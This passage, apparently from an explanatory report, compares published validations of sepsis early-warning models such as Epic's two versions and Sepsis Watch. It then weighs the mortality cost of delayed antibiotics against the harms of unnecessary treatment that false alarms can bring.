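| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, there are 19 false alarms for every true one, and four in five septic patients get no useful warning. The test discards a lot because clinicians usually act early. In 84.8% of the septic stays, they placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, and in nearly half of all septic stays the first order was for lactate.

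An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing, probably because of both the model and unequal record lengths, as in the Berlin study. Septic patients met the criteria a median of five hours after admission. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and those who had none of these orders contributed scores until discharge.

The model also has less data early in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first treatment order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate this effect from the model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell by 0.09 under the same test, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. This suggests that, roughly, more than half of the Epic model's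 loss comes from the harder task and the rest from having less information about clinicians' orders. The first version of the Epic model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

Removing antibiotics from the inputs would only partly solve the problem, because orders for tests such as lactate also reveal a doctor's suspicions. Removing all such variables would lose real information about the patient. The more practical remedy is to keep them and report accuracy before and after the first order, so that a hospital can see how much of the model's performance depends on its doctors' suspicions.

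### The second Epic model

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review, and released it in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a large set of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It is trained on the local hospital's patients to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version.

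In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to version 2 of the model. They defined onset as the first time a patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. To make the sites comparable, they used the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

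| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

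A hospital can't simply copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, for example, it would miss far more than 40% of its cases.

Sensitivity across all septic patients is also below 60%. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour until a complete blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all septic patients in Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Counting them as missed would reduce the sensitivity to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory. Many were probably obviously ill on arrival, so an alert might not have added much, but hospitals should know that the 60% figure excludes them.

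The PPVs count each patient once. Scoring every prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, gave 21 to 35 positive predictions for each correct one. Muting alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number but left the PPV low.

The first version also ran silently on the same patients. At the same 60% sensitivity, its PPV was between 7% and 14%, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2, so the new model roughly halves the false alarms per true one. This is the best evidence that the model improved, because the patients and the definition are identical. The comparison could exaggerate the gain, because only version 2's alerts reached staff, and alerts that prompt cultures and antibiotics can look correct as a result. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, though, so this effect was probably small. Version 2 was also trained locally and the first version wasn't,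 which could exaggerate the gain too. The study doesn't show how well version 2 would work without local training.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Positive predictive value (PPV) alone gives a misleading ranking of the four sites. Oregon has the highest PPV, but it also has the highest rate of sepsis. If 3.5% of patients at every site had sepsis, each site's sensitivity and specificity would give PPVs of about 11% in Michigan, 15% in Oregon, 27% at Emory and 35% at MetroHealth.

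The remaining differences probably come more from the patients than from the software. A typical MetroHealth patient spent about five hours in hospital and received 11 scores, while a typical Michigan patient received 93. Each additional score is another chance of a false alarm. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, often in people who had come in with an infection. The Michigan and Oregon sites are referral centres for complicated illness, where most cases began later in the stay, among patients who already had abnormal results for other reasons.

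Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of the first version, covering more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. The study found the same pattern, with the model doing worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other conditions.

### One model under three definitions

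In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta and colleagues tested the same model on the same patients using different definitions of sepsis. These included Sepsis-3, SEP-1 and the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, which requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction. They trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters from Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern US, and then ran it silently in the health system's nine hospitals from March to August 2024.

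| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median lead time | 3.4 hours | 4.5 hours | 1.4 hours |

The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but its positive predictive value is much lower there than under Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many patients meet the SEP-1 definition of sepsis. Lead time again depends on how each definition sets the time of onset, and is longest under SEP-1, which sets it latest.

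The Sepsis-3 figures come from a threshold of 9, which caught 82.4% of cases and flagged 21.2% of all encounters. Raising the threshold until sensitivity fell to 60% increased the PPV to 20%. The PPV did not pass 50% at any threshold.

Including emergency visits also raises the AUROC. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among the 43,247 patients admitted through the emergency department, whose results better reflect what a ward nurse would see. In this group, a threshold of 18 caught 69.4% of septic patients with a PPV of 19.5%, but flagged more than a third of everyone admitted.

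### Does version 2 still depend on doctors' suspicions?

Both studies of version 2 repeated a form of Kamran and colleagues' test. Dutta and colleagues found no loss of accuracy under Sepsis-3 when they kept only scores from before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they dated Sepsis-3 onset to the first culture or antibiotic, so the ordinary evaluation had already discarded nearly all later scores. Under SEP-1, which dates onset without using those orders, the AUROC fell slightly. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the Sepsis-3 AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

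The four-system study is a better test because its definition of onset also required organ dysfunction, so onset could come well after the first order. Wong, Currey and colleagues moved the onset back to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, leaving it between 0.82 and 0.90 at three sites and at 0.80 in Michigan. Median lead time over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan.

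Version 2 therefore seems to have real predictive power before doctors act, which the first version lacked in Michigan. But the lead times cover only patients the model flagged before clinicians ordered anything. They also don't show that a doctor who saw the alert would have acted on it, since a patient may look well seven hours before anyone orders a test.

A meta-analysis by researchers at Northwell Health in New York found a lower figure for Epic's sepsis model, an average AUROC of 0.65, which is below the range Epic had reported (TechTarget, *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, 2026). It pooled 22 external validation studies of five Epic prediction tools, published up to August 2025 and covering 2.3 million patients. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system validation. The reply is fair for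 the sepsis model, since both large studies of version 2 came out after the search ended. The 0.65 is still relevant to the many hospitals that had not switched to version 2 by then.

### Sepsis Watch and a model for children

A sepsis model can sometimes work at another hospital without retraining. Duke University has used one such model, a neural network called Sepsis Watch, in routine care since 2018. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to past records of 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio from 2020 and 2021. Sepsis, defined as two SIRS criteria, an order for a blood culture and signs of organ damage, occurred in 3.4% of encounters. Although the model was trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015, its AUROC in Ohio ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, as Valan and colleagues (2025) also report in the published version.

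An alert counted as correct only if sepsis followed within 12 hours, and each alert silenced further alerts for eight hours. At a sensitivity of 60%, the PPV was 16% to 24% across the four departments, and the average lead time was 3.4 to 4.9 hours. The researchers put the workload at seven alerts a day in the largest department, but their other figures suggest about 14 if sepsis was as common there as in the whole group.

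Earlier warning can bring many more false alarms. In the largest department, with the alert threshold set at 0.6, the system caught 84% of cases about 4.2 hours early and produced 29 alerts a day, of which one in five was correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 caught almost every case and extended the average lead time to 7.1 hours, but it produced 147 alerts a day, of which about one in 47 was correct.

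Emergency departments are the easiest setting for such a model, and the study excluded patients who became septic within an hour of arrival. The model that succeeded in Ohio might not work as well in intensive care, where the model in the Berlin study lost much of its accuracy.

Sepsis is much rarer in children, which makes false alarms harder to avoid. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports on two children's emergency departments where a pop-up prompted nurses to call a team to the bedside. After the launch, 1,114 of 331,061 visits (0.34%) involved sepsis. The model did worse than its vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the actual threshold and timing of alerts. With sepsis in 0.34% of visits, even a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a PPV of only about 5%, or 18 false alarms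 for each true one.

The alerts may still have been useful. After the launch, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner on average and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, although the second difference was borderline. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain some of the improvement.

### Intensive care

The evidence on deployed systems is thinnest for intensive care. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not report intensive care results separately. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

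One reason is that the usual warning signs are less distinctive in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) compared septic and non-septic patients in nine services of one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical variables differed significantly between the two groups, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients as well as the size of the difference, so these percentages may exaggerate the contrast. Lactate was the only variable associated with sepsis in all nine services.

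Sepsis is even harder to predict in patients who stay in intensive care for weeks. *Machine Learning Model for Sepsis Prediction in Prolonged and Chronic Critical Illness* (Yadgarov, Rebrova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts sepsis in the next six hours, developed from the records of 575 such patients at a Moscow centre. Their median stay was 42 days, and 336 of them developed sepsis. No hospital has used the model for live alerts, so the results show what might be possible rather than how a deployed system performs.

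The system's sensitivity was 60% to 87% and its positive predictive value 16% to 21%, depending on the threshold. The headline AUROC of 0.82 was calculated on data that included the patients used for training. The AUROC was 0.75 on the 20% of the data held back for testing, and 0.47 on US intensive care patients with acute illness.

The PPV may also be higher than a system that runs every hour would achieve. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, it implies that sepsis followed within six hours in about 5% of cases. If each of the 336 patients had one onset, only about 0.5% of the 388,914 recorded patient-hours would fall in the six hours before it, and the PPV would be close to 2%. Repeated episodes in the same patient would narrow that gap. Yadgarov and colleagues call the PPV "worthless" and suggest that the model is better at ruling sepsis out, with more than 97% of its negative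 predictions correct, but predicting "no sepsis" every time would be correct in about 95% of cases.

### Which differences come from the model

The table gives the most comparable results. All rows count each patient once except the Sepsis Watch row, which counts alerts after muting, and the Moscow row, which counts hourly predictions.

| System and setting | Sepsis definition | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Lead time |
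|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic 1, Michigan hospital stays | CDC criteria and diagnosis codes | 6 | 33% | 12% | Not reported |
| Epic 1, Michigan, before any order | CDC criteria or SEP-1 | 6 | 20% | 5% | Not reported |
| Epic 1, Houston emergency departments, alerts before onset | Sepsis-3 | 6 | About 21% | About 16% | Median 0, including late alerts |
| Epic 2, four US health systems | Sepsis-3 | 14–37 | 60% | 13–26% | Median 1.9–10.3 hours |
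| Epic 2, Mass General Brigham | Sepsis-3 | 9 | 82% | 11% | Median 3.4 hours |
| Epic 2, three Boston-area hospitals | Cultures, antibiotics and qSOFA | 25 | 62% | 14.5% | Median 2 hours |
| Sepsis Watch, four Ohio emergency departments | SIRS, blood culture and organ damage | Set for each site | 60% | 16–24% | Average 3.4–4.9 hours |
| Moscow model, long-stay intensive care | Sepsis-3 | Several | 60–87% | 16–21% | Within 6 hours |

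The four-system study compared Epic's first and second versions on the same patients under the same definition of sepsis, so the improvement it found reflects a difference between the models. The difference between 33% sensitivity in Michigan in 2021 and 60% in the later study is not good evidence of that improvement, because the later researchers adjusted the alert threshold to reach 60% and used a different definition of sepsis.

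Definitions and counting rules explain other large gaps. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV ranged from 5.9% to 11.4% for the same model and patients. In Houston, it rose from 7.6% to 31.4% when the researchers extended the window from six hours to the whole stay. In the Boston-area hospitals, Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. These gaps are at least as large as the one between the two Epic models.

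Most of the variation in the version 2 results comes from differences in thresholds and patients. Mass General Brigham reached 82% sensitivity by accepting more false alarms, and at 60% sensitivity its PPV falls within the range of the four other health systems. Sepsis Watch also falls within that range, but its sepsis definition, 12-hour window and emergency-department patients all differ from those in the Epic studies. The figures therefore can't show which of the two products is better, which would require running both on the same patients.

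Every sensitivity based on Sepsis-3 also leaves out the patients who matter most to an early-warning system, those with sepsis whom no doctor suspected. The definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so these patients count as not septic. Studies therefore count an alert for one of them as a false alarm and the absence of an alert as correct. Definitions that don't require a treatment order can find some of these patients. In Kamran and colleagues' Michigan data, 228 of the 3,766 septic stays had no order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids that suggested treatment for sepsis. Some of these patients may have been ill for other reasons, and only a doctor reading each chart could tell how many were missed cases of sepsis.

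## What late treatment and unnecessary treatment do to patients

The best alert threshold depends on how often missed cases and false alarms happen and how much harm each does. Observational studies suggest that each hour's delay in giving antibiotics causes about 20 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in septic shock, but only three or four per 1,000 in milder cases. A false alarm that leads only to an examination takes a few minutes of staff time. If it leads to antibiotics, the drugs can injure the kidneys or cause a bowel infection, though they rarely kill. All these figures are uncertain, mainly because researchers can seldom assign septic patients at random to wait for treatment.

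### What an hour's delay costs

*Duration of hypotension before initiation of effective antimicrobial therapy* (Kumar and colleagues, 2006) gives the highest well-known estimate of how much survival drops when antibiotics are delayed. It covers septic shock patients in 14 intensive care units in Canada and the United States between 1989 and 2004. According to a summary by The Bottom Line, a website that reviews critical care research, the main analysis included 2,154 patients who first received an effective antibiotic after their blood pressure had fallen. Survival was 82.7% when the drug came within half an hour of the fall, and 42% when it took up to six hours. Over those six hours, each hour of delay was associated with an average drop in survival of 7.6 percentage points.

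Two larger studies from emergency departments found much smaller effects. In *The Timing of Early Antibiotics and Hospital Mortality in Sepsis*, Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues (2017) analysed 35,000 patients at 21 hospitals in Northern California, all of whom received antibiotics within six hours of arrival. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, each hour of delay was associated with 9% higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.09). That was 1.8 extra deaths per 100 patients in septic shock, 0.4 in "severe sepsis" and 0.3 in "sepsis". In this older terminology, severe sepsis meant sepsis with signs of organ dysfunction, so it is the group closest to Sepsis-3 without shock.

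*Time to treatment and mortality during mandated emergency care for sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used records of 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State, which had begun to require sepsis protocols. The odds of death were 4% higher for each hour until antibiotics. Mortality was about three percentage points higher among patients whose cultures, lactate test and antibiotics were completed at six hours than among those who had them within the first hour, or roughly 0.6 points per hour.

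Kumar and colleagues measured the time to an antibiotic that worked against the infection, whereas the later studies measured the time to the first one that looked suitable. According to *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*, 20–40% of septic patients start on an inappropriate drug, and an earlier first dose may help them little. Kumar's patients were also much sicker and waited much longer. More than half died, and the median delay was six hours, compared with about one hour in New York and two in California. Care has also changed a great deal since the 1990s. For these reasons, 7.6 points an hour is a poor estimate for a hospital today.

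### How late patients differ from early ones

In all three studies, doctors decided whom to treat first, so comparing early and late treatment also means comparing two different groups of patients. This problem is called confounding.

Doctors hurry when a patient is obviously very ill, so confounding by severity makes early treatment look worse than it is. In a California study, patients treated in the first hour had the highest crude mortality, at 11.4%, compared with 9.5% for those treated in the second hour. The benefit of faster treatment appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. If that adjustment was incomplete, the true benefit is larger than they reported.

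Other differences push the estimate the other way, making early treatment look more effective than it is. Suppose that 8% of patients with obvious infections die and 14% of those with vague symptoms, regardless of how quickly they are treated. If a fifth of the early group and three-fifths of the late group have vague symptoms, mortality will be 9.2% in the early group and 11.6% in the late one. Early treatment would appear to save 2.4 lives per 100 patients even though it had no effect. A well-staffed hospital may also give antibiotics sooner and provide better care in general.

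Seymour and colleagues calculated that, to explain their result, such a hidden factor would have to be at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and raise the odds of death by more than 35%. Many features of an illness raise the odds of death that much, but one is unlikely to become twice as common with a single hour's delay. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, a 2026 study of 29,647 adults, examined the most obvious candidate, symptoms before arrival, such as fever. These symptoms were associated with the timing of antibiotics, but timely treatment was still associated with lower mortality after the researchers adjusted for them.

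Not every observational study finds an effect of delay. *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis* reports an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.03) for each hour of delay among 2,215 patients. The study had only 179 patients in shock by the Sepsis-3 definition, and their odds ratio of 1.03 (0.94 to 1.12) is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one.

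In Kumar's study, patients already on antibiotics before shock began had a mortality of 52.2%, about the same as those who first received them five or six hours after it began, according to ClinCalc's *Kumar 2006 Brief Summary* (2013). The patients already on antibiotics were treated earliest, but the study included only those who went into shock anyway, so the comparison can't show how many people early antibiotics save. A sepsis alert's records have the same limitation, because a patient treated in time looks like a false alarm.

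### The ambulance trial

Random assignment removes these differences. *Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam, Oskam and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial in the Netherlands. Ambulance crews enrolled 2,698 patients with a suspected infection, an abnormal temperature and a fast pulse or fast breathing. Half were meant to receive the antibiotic ceftriaxone in the ambulance, and the others had usual care. The treated group got antibiotics about 96 minutes sooner. After 28 days, 8% of each group had died (relative risk 0.95, confidence interval 0.74 to 1.24).

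This trial is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter outside shock, though people often cite it for that. The researchers had planned for a fall in mortality of six percentage points, which was unlikely when only 8% of patients died. If the California estimates are right, treating patients 96 minutes earlier should have saved about 0.7 lives per 100 in a group with this mix of severity. The trial found 0.4 lives saved per 100, with an interval from 2.5 saved to 1.7 lost, so it fits the California estimates as well as it fits no effect. Detecting a difference of 0.7 per 100 would require more than 20,000 patients in each group.

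The trial rules out an effect close to Kumar's figure in patients with ordinary sepsis. If each hour of delay raised mortality by 7.6 percentage points, treatment 96 minutes earlier would have saved 12 lives per 100 patients, which is more than the number per 100 who died in either group. The trial provides little evidence about shock because only 103 patients had it. Of those, 29% died in the treated group and 27% in the other.

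The trial also had practical problems. Some crews opened the sealed envelopes until they found one that assigned the patient to antibiotics, which left 1,535 patients in the treated group and 1,137 in the other, though the groups still looked similar at the start. About a fifth of all patients were already taking oral antibiotics, which would shrink any benefit. UBC Emergency Medicine's *Publication Highlight* (2025) describes a later trial that avoids the envelope problem by comparing ceftriaxone with a placebo injection. The trial listing on Tundra Space gives an enrolment of 2,061 and a completion date of November 2025. With that many patients, the later trial too could detect only a large effect.

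| Study | Patients | Extra deaths per 100 for each hour of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Septic shock, intensive care | 7.6 |
| Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues | Septic shock, emergency departments | 1.8 |
| Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues | Severe sepsis, emergency departments | 0.4 |
| Liu, Fielding-Singh and colleagues | Sepsis without organ dysfunction, emergency departments | 0.3 |
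| Seymour and colleagues | Severe sepsis and shock, emergency departments | About 0.6, for the whole bundle of care |
| Alam and colleagues (randomised) | Mostly without shock, ambulances | About 0.2, from 1.1 fewer to 1.6 more |

### Why delay costs more in shock

Delay adds more deaths in shock than in milder sepsis mainly because patients in shock already have a higher risk of dying. In California, 3.9% of patients with sepsis but no organ dysfunction died, compared with 26% of those in shock. Raising the odds of death by 9% adds about 0.3 deaths per 100 patients in the first group and 1.7 in the second, or about five times as many. The relative harm of delay may also be somewhat greater in shock, where the odds ratio was 1.14, compared with 1.07 to 1.09 in the other groups. The New York data show a similar pattern, with an odds ratio for delay in the whole bundle of 1.05 for patients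 on vasopressors and 1.02 for the rest.

Antibiotics can't help a patient who has no bacterial infection, and patients diagnosed with sepsis are less likely to have one when their illness is milder. This probably adds to the difference.

The harm of a missed case is the hourly increase in mortality multiplied by the number of hours sooner that an alert would have led to treatment. If alerts would have brought antibiotics forward by three hours, missing these cases causes about 12 additional deaths per 1,000 patients with severe sepsis and 54 per 1,000 in shock. This calculation assumes that each hour of delay is equally harmful, which the studies support only roughly and only for the first several hours.

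### What the guideline asks of doctors

The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guideline (Prescott and colleagues) bases its time limits on the same distinction. The one-hour target applies to probable sepsis and any possible shock, while doctors have up to three hours to investigate possible sepsis without shock. These limits are unchanged from 2021.

The panel pooled 42 observational studies covering 190,896 patients with two newer observational studies and two randomised trials. Early antibiotics were associated with lower mortality, most consistently in patients with shock, but the confidence intervals were wide enough to include no effect. Neither trial found a benefit, but both enrolled mainly patients without shock, and the difference in treatment time between groups was well under three hours. For antibiotics given before arrival at hospital, the odds ratio for death was 0.58 in the pooled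 observational studies and 0.85 in the trials. The difference could be due to confounding or to sicker patients in the observational studies.

The one-hour limits are strong recommendations based on very-low-certainty evidence. Azevedo, Myatra and Hammond (2026), in *Using the 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines in Practice*, report the objection that protocols based largely on expert consensus may not suit every patient and may discourage individual judgement. According to *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, the Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to support the 2016 version of the one-hour rule because it feared that an hour left too little time to investigate and would lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

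The guideline's time limit for antibiotics starts when someone recognises or suspects sepsis, and an alert alone is not recognition. At the four health systems that tested the second Epic model, 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A flagged patient is therefore more likely to have another diagnosis, and sepsis is at best "possible" in the guideline's terms unless the examination adds evidence for it. If the patient's blood pressure is normal, an alert is a reason to investigate but is by itself a poor reason to give antibiotics. If the patient also has signs of shock, the guideline calls for antibiotics within the hour, before most test results can show whether the alarm was false.

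### When a false alarm ends in treatment

Prescott and colleagues estimate that 10–30% of patients treated for sepsis turn out not to have a bacterial infection, even when a doctor decides whom to treat. In the Dutch trial, 7% of the patients who received ceftriaxone in the ambulance had no further antibiotics in hospital, mainly because doctors suspected a virus.

*Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients* lists the risks of giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. They include kidney damage, a low platelet count, confusion, allergic reactions and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea once antibiotics have killed the gut bacteria that compete with it. Unnecessary treatment also contributes to antibiotic resistance, which harms other patients as well as the person treated.

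The usual source for how often these harms occur is *Association of Adverse Events With Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Patients* (Tamma and colleagues, 2017), a study of 1,488 medical inpatients at one US hospital. One in five patients had an adverse event that reviewers attributed to an antibiotic. The rate was also 20% among courses the reviewers judged unnecessary, which led to seven *C. difficile* infections, about one for every 40 such courses. Kidney problems affected about 3% of all patients. The study had no untreated comparison group, so the reviewers may have blamed antibiotics for some harm that the underlying illness caused. Many of the events were also minor, but patients without an infection face these risks with no benefit from the antibiotic.

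The breadth of the antibiotic may matter too. Rhee and colleagues (2020) examined 17,430 patients with culture-positive sepsis at 104 US hospitals. Two-thirds received drugs aimed at resistant bacteria, but only 13.6% had a resistant Gram-positive organism and 13.2% a resistant Gram-negative one. Unnecessarily broad treatment was associated with 22% higher odds of death, and inadequate treatment with 19% higher odds. Doctors choose broader drugs for patients who worry them, so the 22% figure calls for the same caution as the observational estimates of delay. If unnecessarily broad treatment causes even part of that increase, an alert that hurries doctors into the broadest available drugs could harm patients who do have sepsis.

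Faster treatment does not have to mean more treatment, though. Kaiser Permanente's *Early antibiotics for sepsis supported in new study* describes an analysis of many hospitals that gave antibiotics for sepsis earlier with no rise in overall antibiotic use or resistance. They may have treated the same patients sooner, or stopped unneeded courses early. This finding is reassuring about campaigns to speed up care, but a system that flags four patients without sepsis for every one with it puts more strain on doctors' ability to tell them apart.

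Fluids are the other common treatment. Prescott and colleagues write that harm from them generally occurs at volumes well above the first 30 mL/kg, for example above 50 mL/kg, which is 3.5 litres for a 70 kg adult. One unneeded bolus should therefore do little harm to most people. Azevedo and colleagues think a fixed volume may contribute to fluid overload because patients vary so much. The risk seems greatest when heart failure causes the false alarm, because two litres of fluid can then cause pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). Heart disease was one of the main causes of false alarms in the Alabama pilot. The benefit of giving fluids quickly is also less clear than it is for antibiotics. In New York, the time taken to finish the first bolus had no detectable association with death, although the sickest patients probably got fluids first, which would hide a benefit.

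A heart failure patient mistakenly treated for sepsis also waits longer for the right treatment. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, a systematic review, concludes that taking time to consider other causes could help prevent both misdiagnosis and needless antibiotics. The delay is hard to measure because the record shows when clinicians made the correct diagnosis, but not when they would have made it without the alert. This delay could be the worst result of a false alarm if the patient actually has a bleed or a blocked artery in the lung.

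### When it ends in an examination

Most false alarms need not lead to unnecessary treatment. If a nurse checks the patient and finds an obvious explanation, the nurse loses a few minutes. The patient may have a little blood drawn for a lactate test and lose some sleep. The greater harm is probably that the nurse becomes less willing to answer the next alert.

The average harm from a false alarm therefore depends heavily on how often false alarms lead to treatment. In the ward study, 13.2% of flagged patients received antibiotics or similar drugs within 48 hours even though no doctor saw an alert. This gives a rough baseline, though some of these patients were septic. Showing doctors the alerts might raise that figure. A hospital could measure the effect of its own alerts by comparing how often flagged patients start antibiotics during a silent run and after the alerts go live.

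Tests can also lead to unnecessary treatment. Alam and colleagues found more Gram-positive bacteria in cultures from the ambulance group and interpreted this as a sign that more of the samples were contaminated. A contaminated culture looks like an infection until the laboratory or a doctor recognizes the contamination, and the patient may get days of antibiotics in the meantime.

Doctors can follow an alert with a quick blood test to help avoid unnecessary treatment, but so far that has not been the test's main effect. In the PRONTO trial at 20 hospital emergency departments, doctors used a rapid test for procalcitonin, a protein that tends to rise in bacterial infection, alongside the NEWS2 score. ReachMD's *PRONTO Trial Finds Mortality Drop With Procalcitonin Plus NEWS2* (2026) reports that about the same share of patients had started intravenous antibiotics by three hours with the test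 as without it. Mortality at 28 days was still lower in the tested group, so the test may have changed something other than how many patients got antibiotics early.

### Unnecessary courses for each avoided death

Roughly weighing the harm of late treatment against that of unnecessary treatment requires a number that no study above measured, the chance that an unnecessary course of antibiotics kills the patient. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, which would follow if one course in 40 led to *C. difficile*, as in Tamma's study, and one in 25 of those infections were fatal. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000. If a doctor stops treatment the next morning after a single dose, the risk is probably near the lower end of that range. Alam and colleagues saw no serious adverse events among some 1,500 patients given one dose, but that could happen by chance even if the risk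 were as high as 1 in 500.

Counting deaths only, one avoided death then justifies 1,000 unnecessary courses, with a range of 500 to 5,000. That number is the same in shock and in milder sepsis. What changes is how many septic patients doctors must treat an hour sooner to avoid the death. On the California estimates, it takes 56 patients in shock, 250 with severe sepsis, or 333 with sepsis and no organ dysfunction. Dividing the courses by the patients gives the number of unnecessary courses that would cancel the benefit of treating one septic patient an hour sooner:

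| Patients treated an hour sooner | If 1 course in 500 is fatal | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic shock | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| Severe sepsis | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Sepsis without organ dysfunction | 1.5 | 3 | 15 |

According to the single-decision threshold formula with the middle column's values, giving antibiotics an hour sooner is worthwhile when the probability of sepsis is above 5% in a patient with signs of shock, 20% in one with organ dysfunction, and 25% in one with neither. These thresholds apply to treatment, not to an alert that only prompts an examination.

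The estimates for delay are as uncertain as those for antibiotics. The California confidence intervals alone would put the 18 anywhere between 8 and 30, the 4 between 1 and 8, and the 3 between almost zero and 6. If half of the association with delay is confounding, every number in the table halves. Harms short of death would also change the numbers. If 100 adverse events counted as one death, Tamma's rate of one in five would add the equivalent of two deaths per 1,000 courses, and the middle column would shrink to about 6, 1.3 and 1. Faster treatment presumably also spares some survivors lasting disability, which would raise the numbers again. The ordering stays the same in all these cases, as long as the relative harm of delay is at least as great in shock.

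The results in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* (Brann, Sterling and colleagues, 2024) suggest how close an alert might come to these limits. The paper describes one model that reads the triage nurse's notes and vital signs, and a second that adds laboratory results each hour. At triage, the first model flagged 87% of septic patients, and 18% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Together, the two models flagged 68% of septic patients at least one hour before the first order for intravenous antibiotics, 50% at least two hours before and 36% at least three hours before. (These figures include patients with no antibiotic order in the first 12 hours.) If we count at most three hours per patient, that is about 1,540 hours of possible time saved per 1,000 septic patients, with about 4,000 false alarms from the triage model alone.

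If doctors acted on every true alert at once and all 1,000 patients had severe sepsis, the 1,540 hours would avoid about six deaths. If everyone with a false alarm also received antibiotics, there would be about 650 unnecessary courses for each death avoided. The alerts would then prevent more deaths than they caused if one unnecessary course in 1,000 were fatal, but not if one in 500 were. Even at one in 1,000, they would cause more deaths than they prevented if half of the delay effect were confounding, or if doctors acted on only half of the true alerts, because either would double the number of unnecessary courses per death avoided. If examinations filtered out nine in ten of the false alarms, that number would drop to about 65, well below the level at which the alerts would do more harm than good under all of these assumptions.

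Saving the same hours for 1,000 patients in shock would avoid about 28 deaths. If doctors treated every false alarm, they would give about 140 unnecessary courses of antibiotics for each death avoided. This estimate is too favourable to the alert, because shock is easier to recognise and an alert would therefore save less time. In California, patients in shock already got antibiotics after a median of 1.7 hours, compared with 2.3 hours for those without organ dysfunction. An alert could most help patients who are heading for shock but don't yet look ill, and none of the timing studies measured the benefit of treating them sooner.

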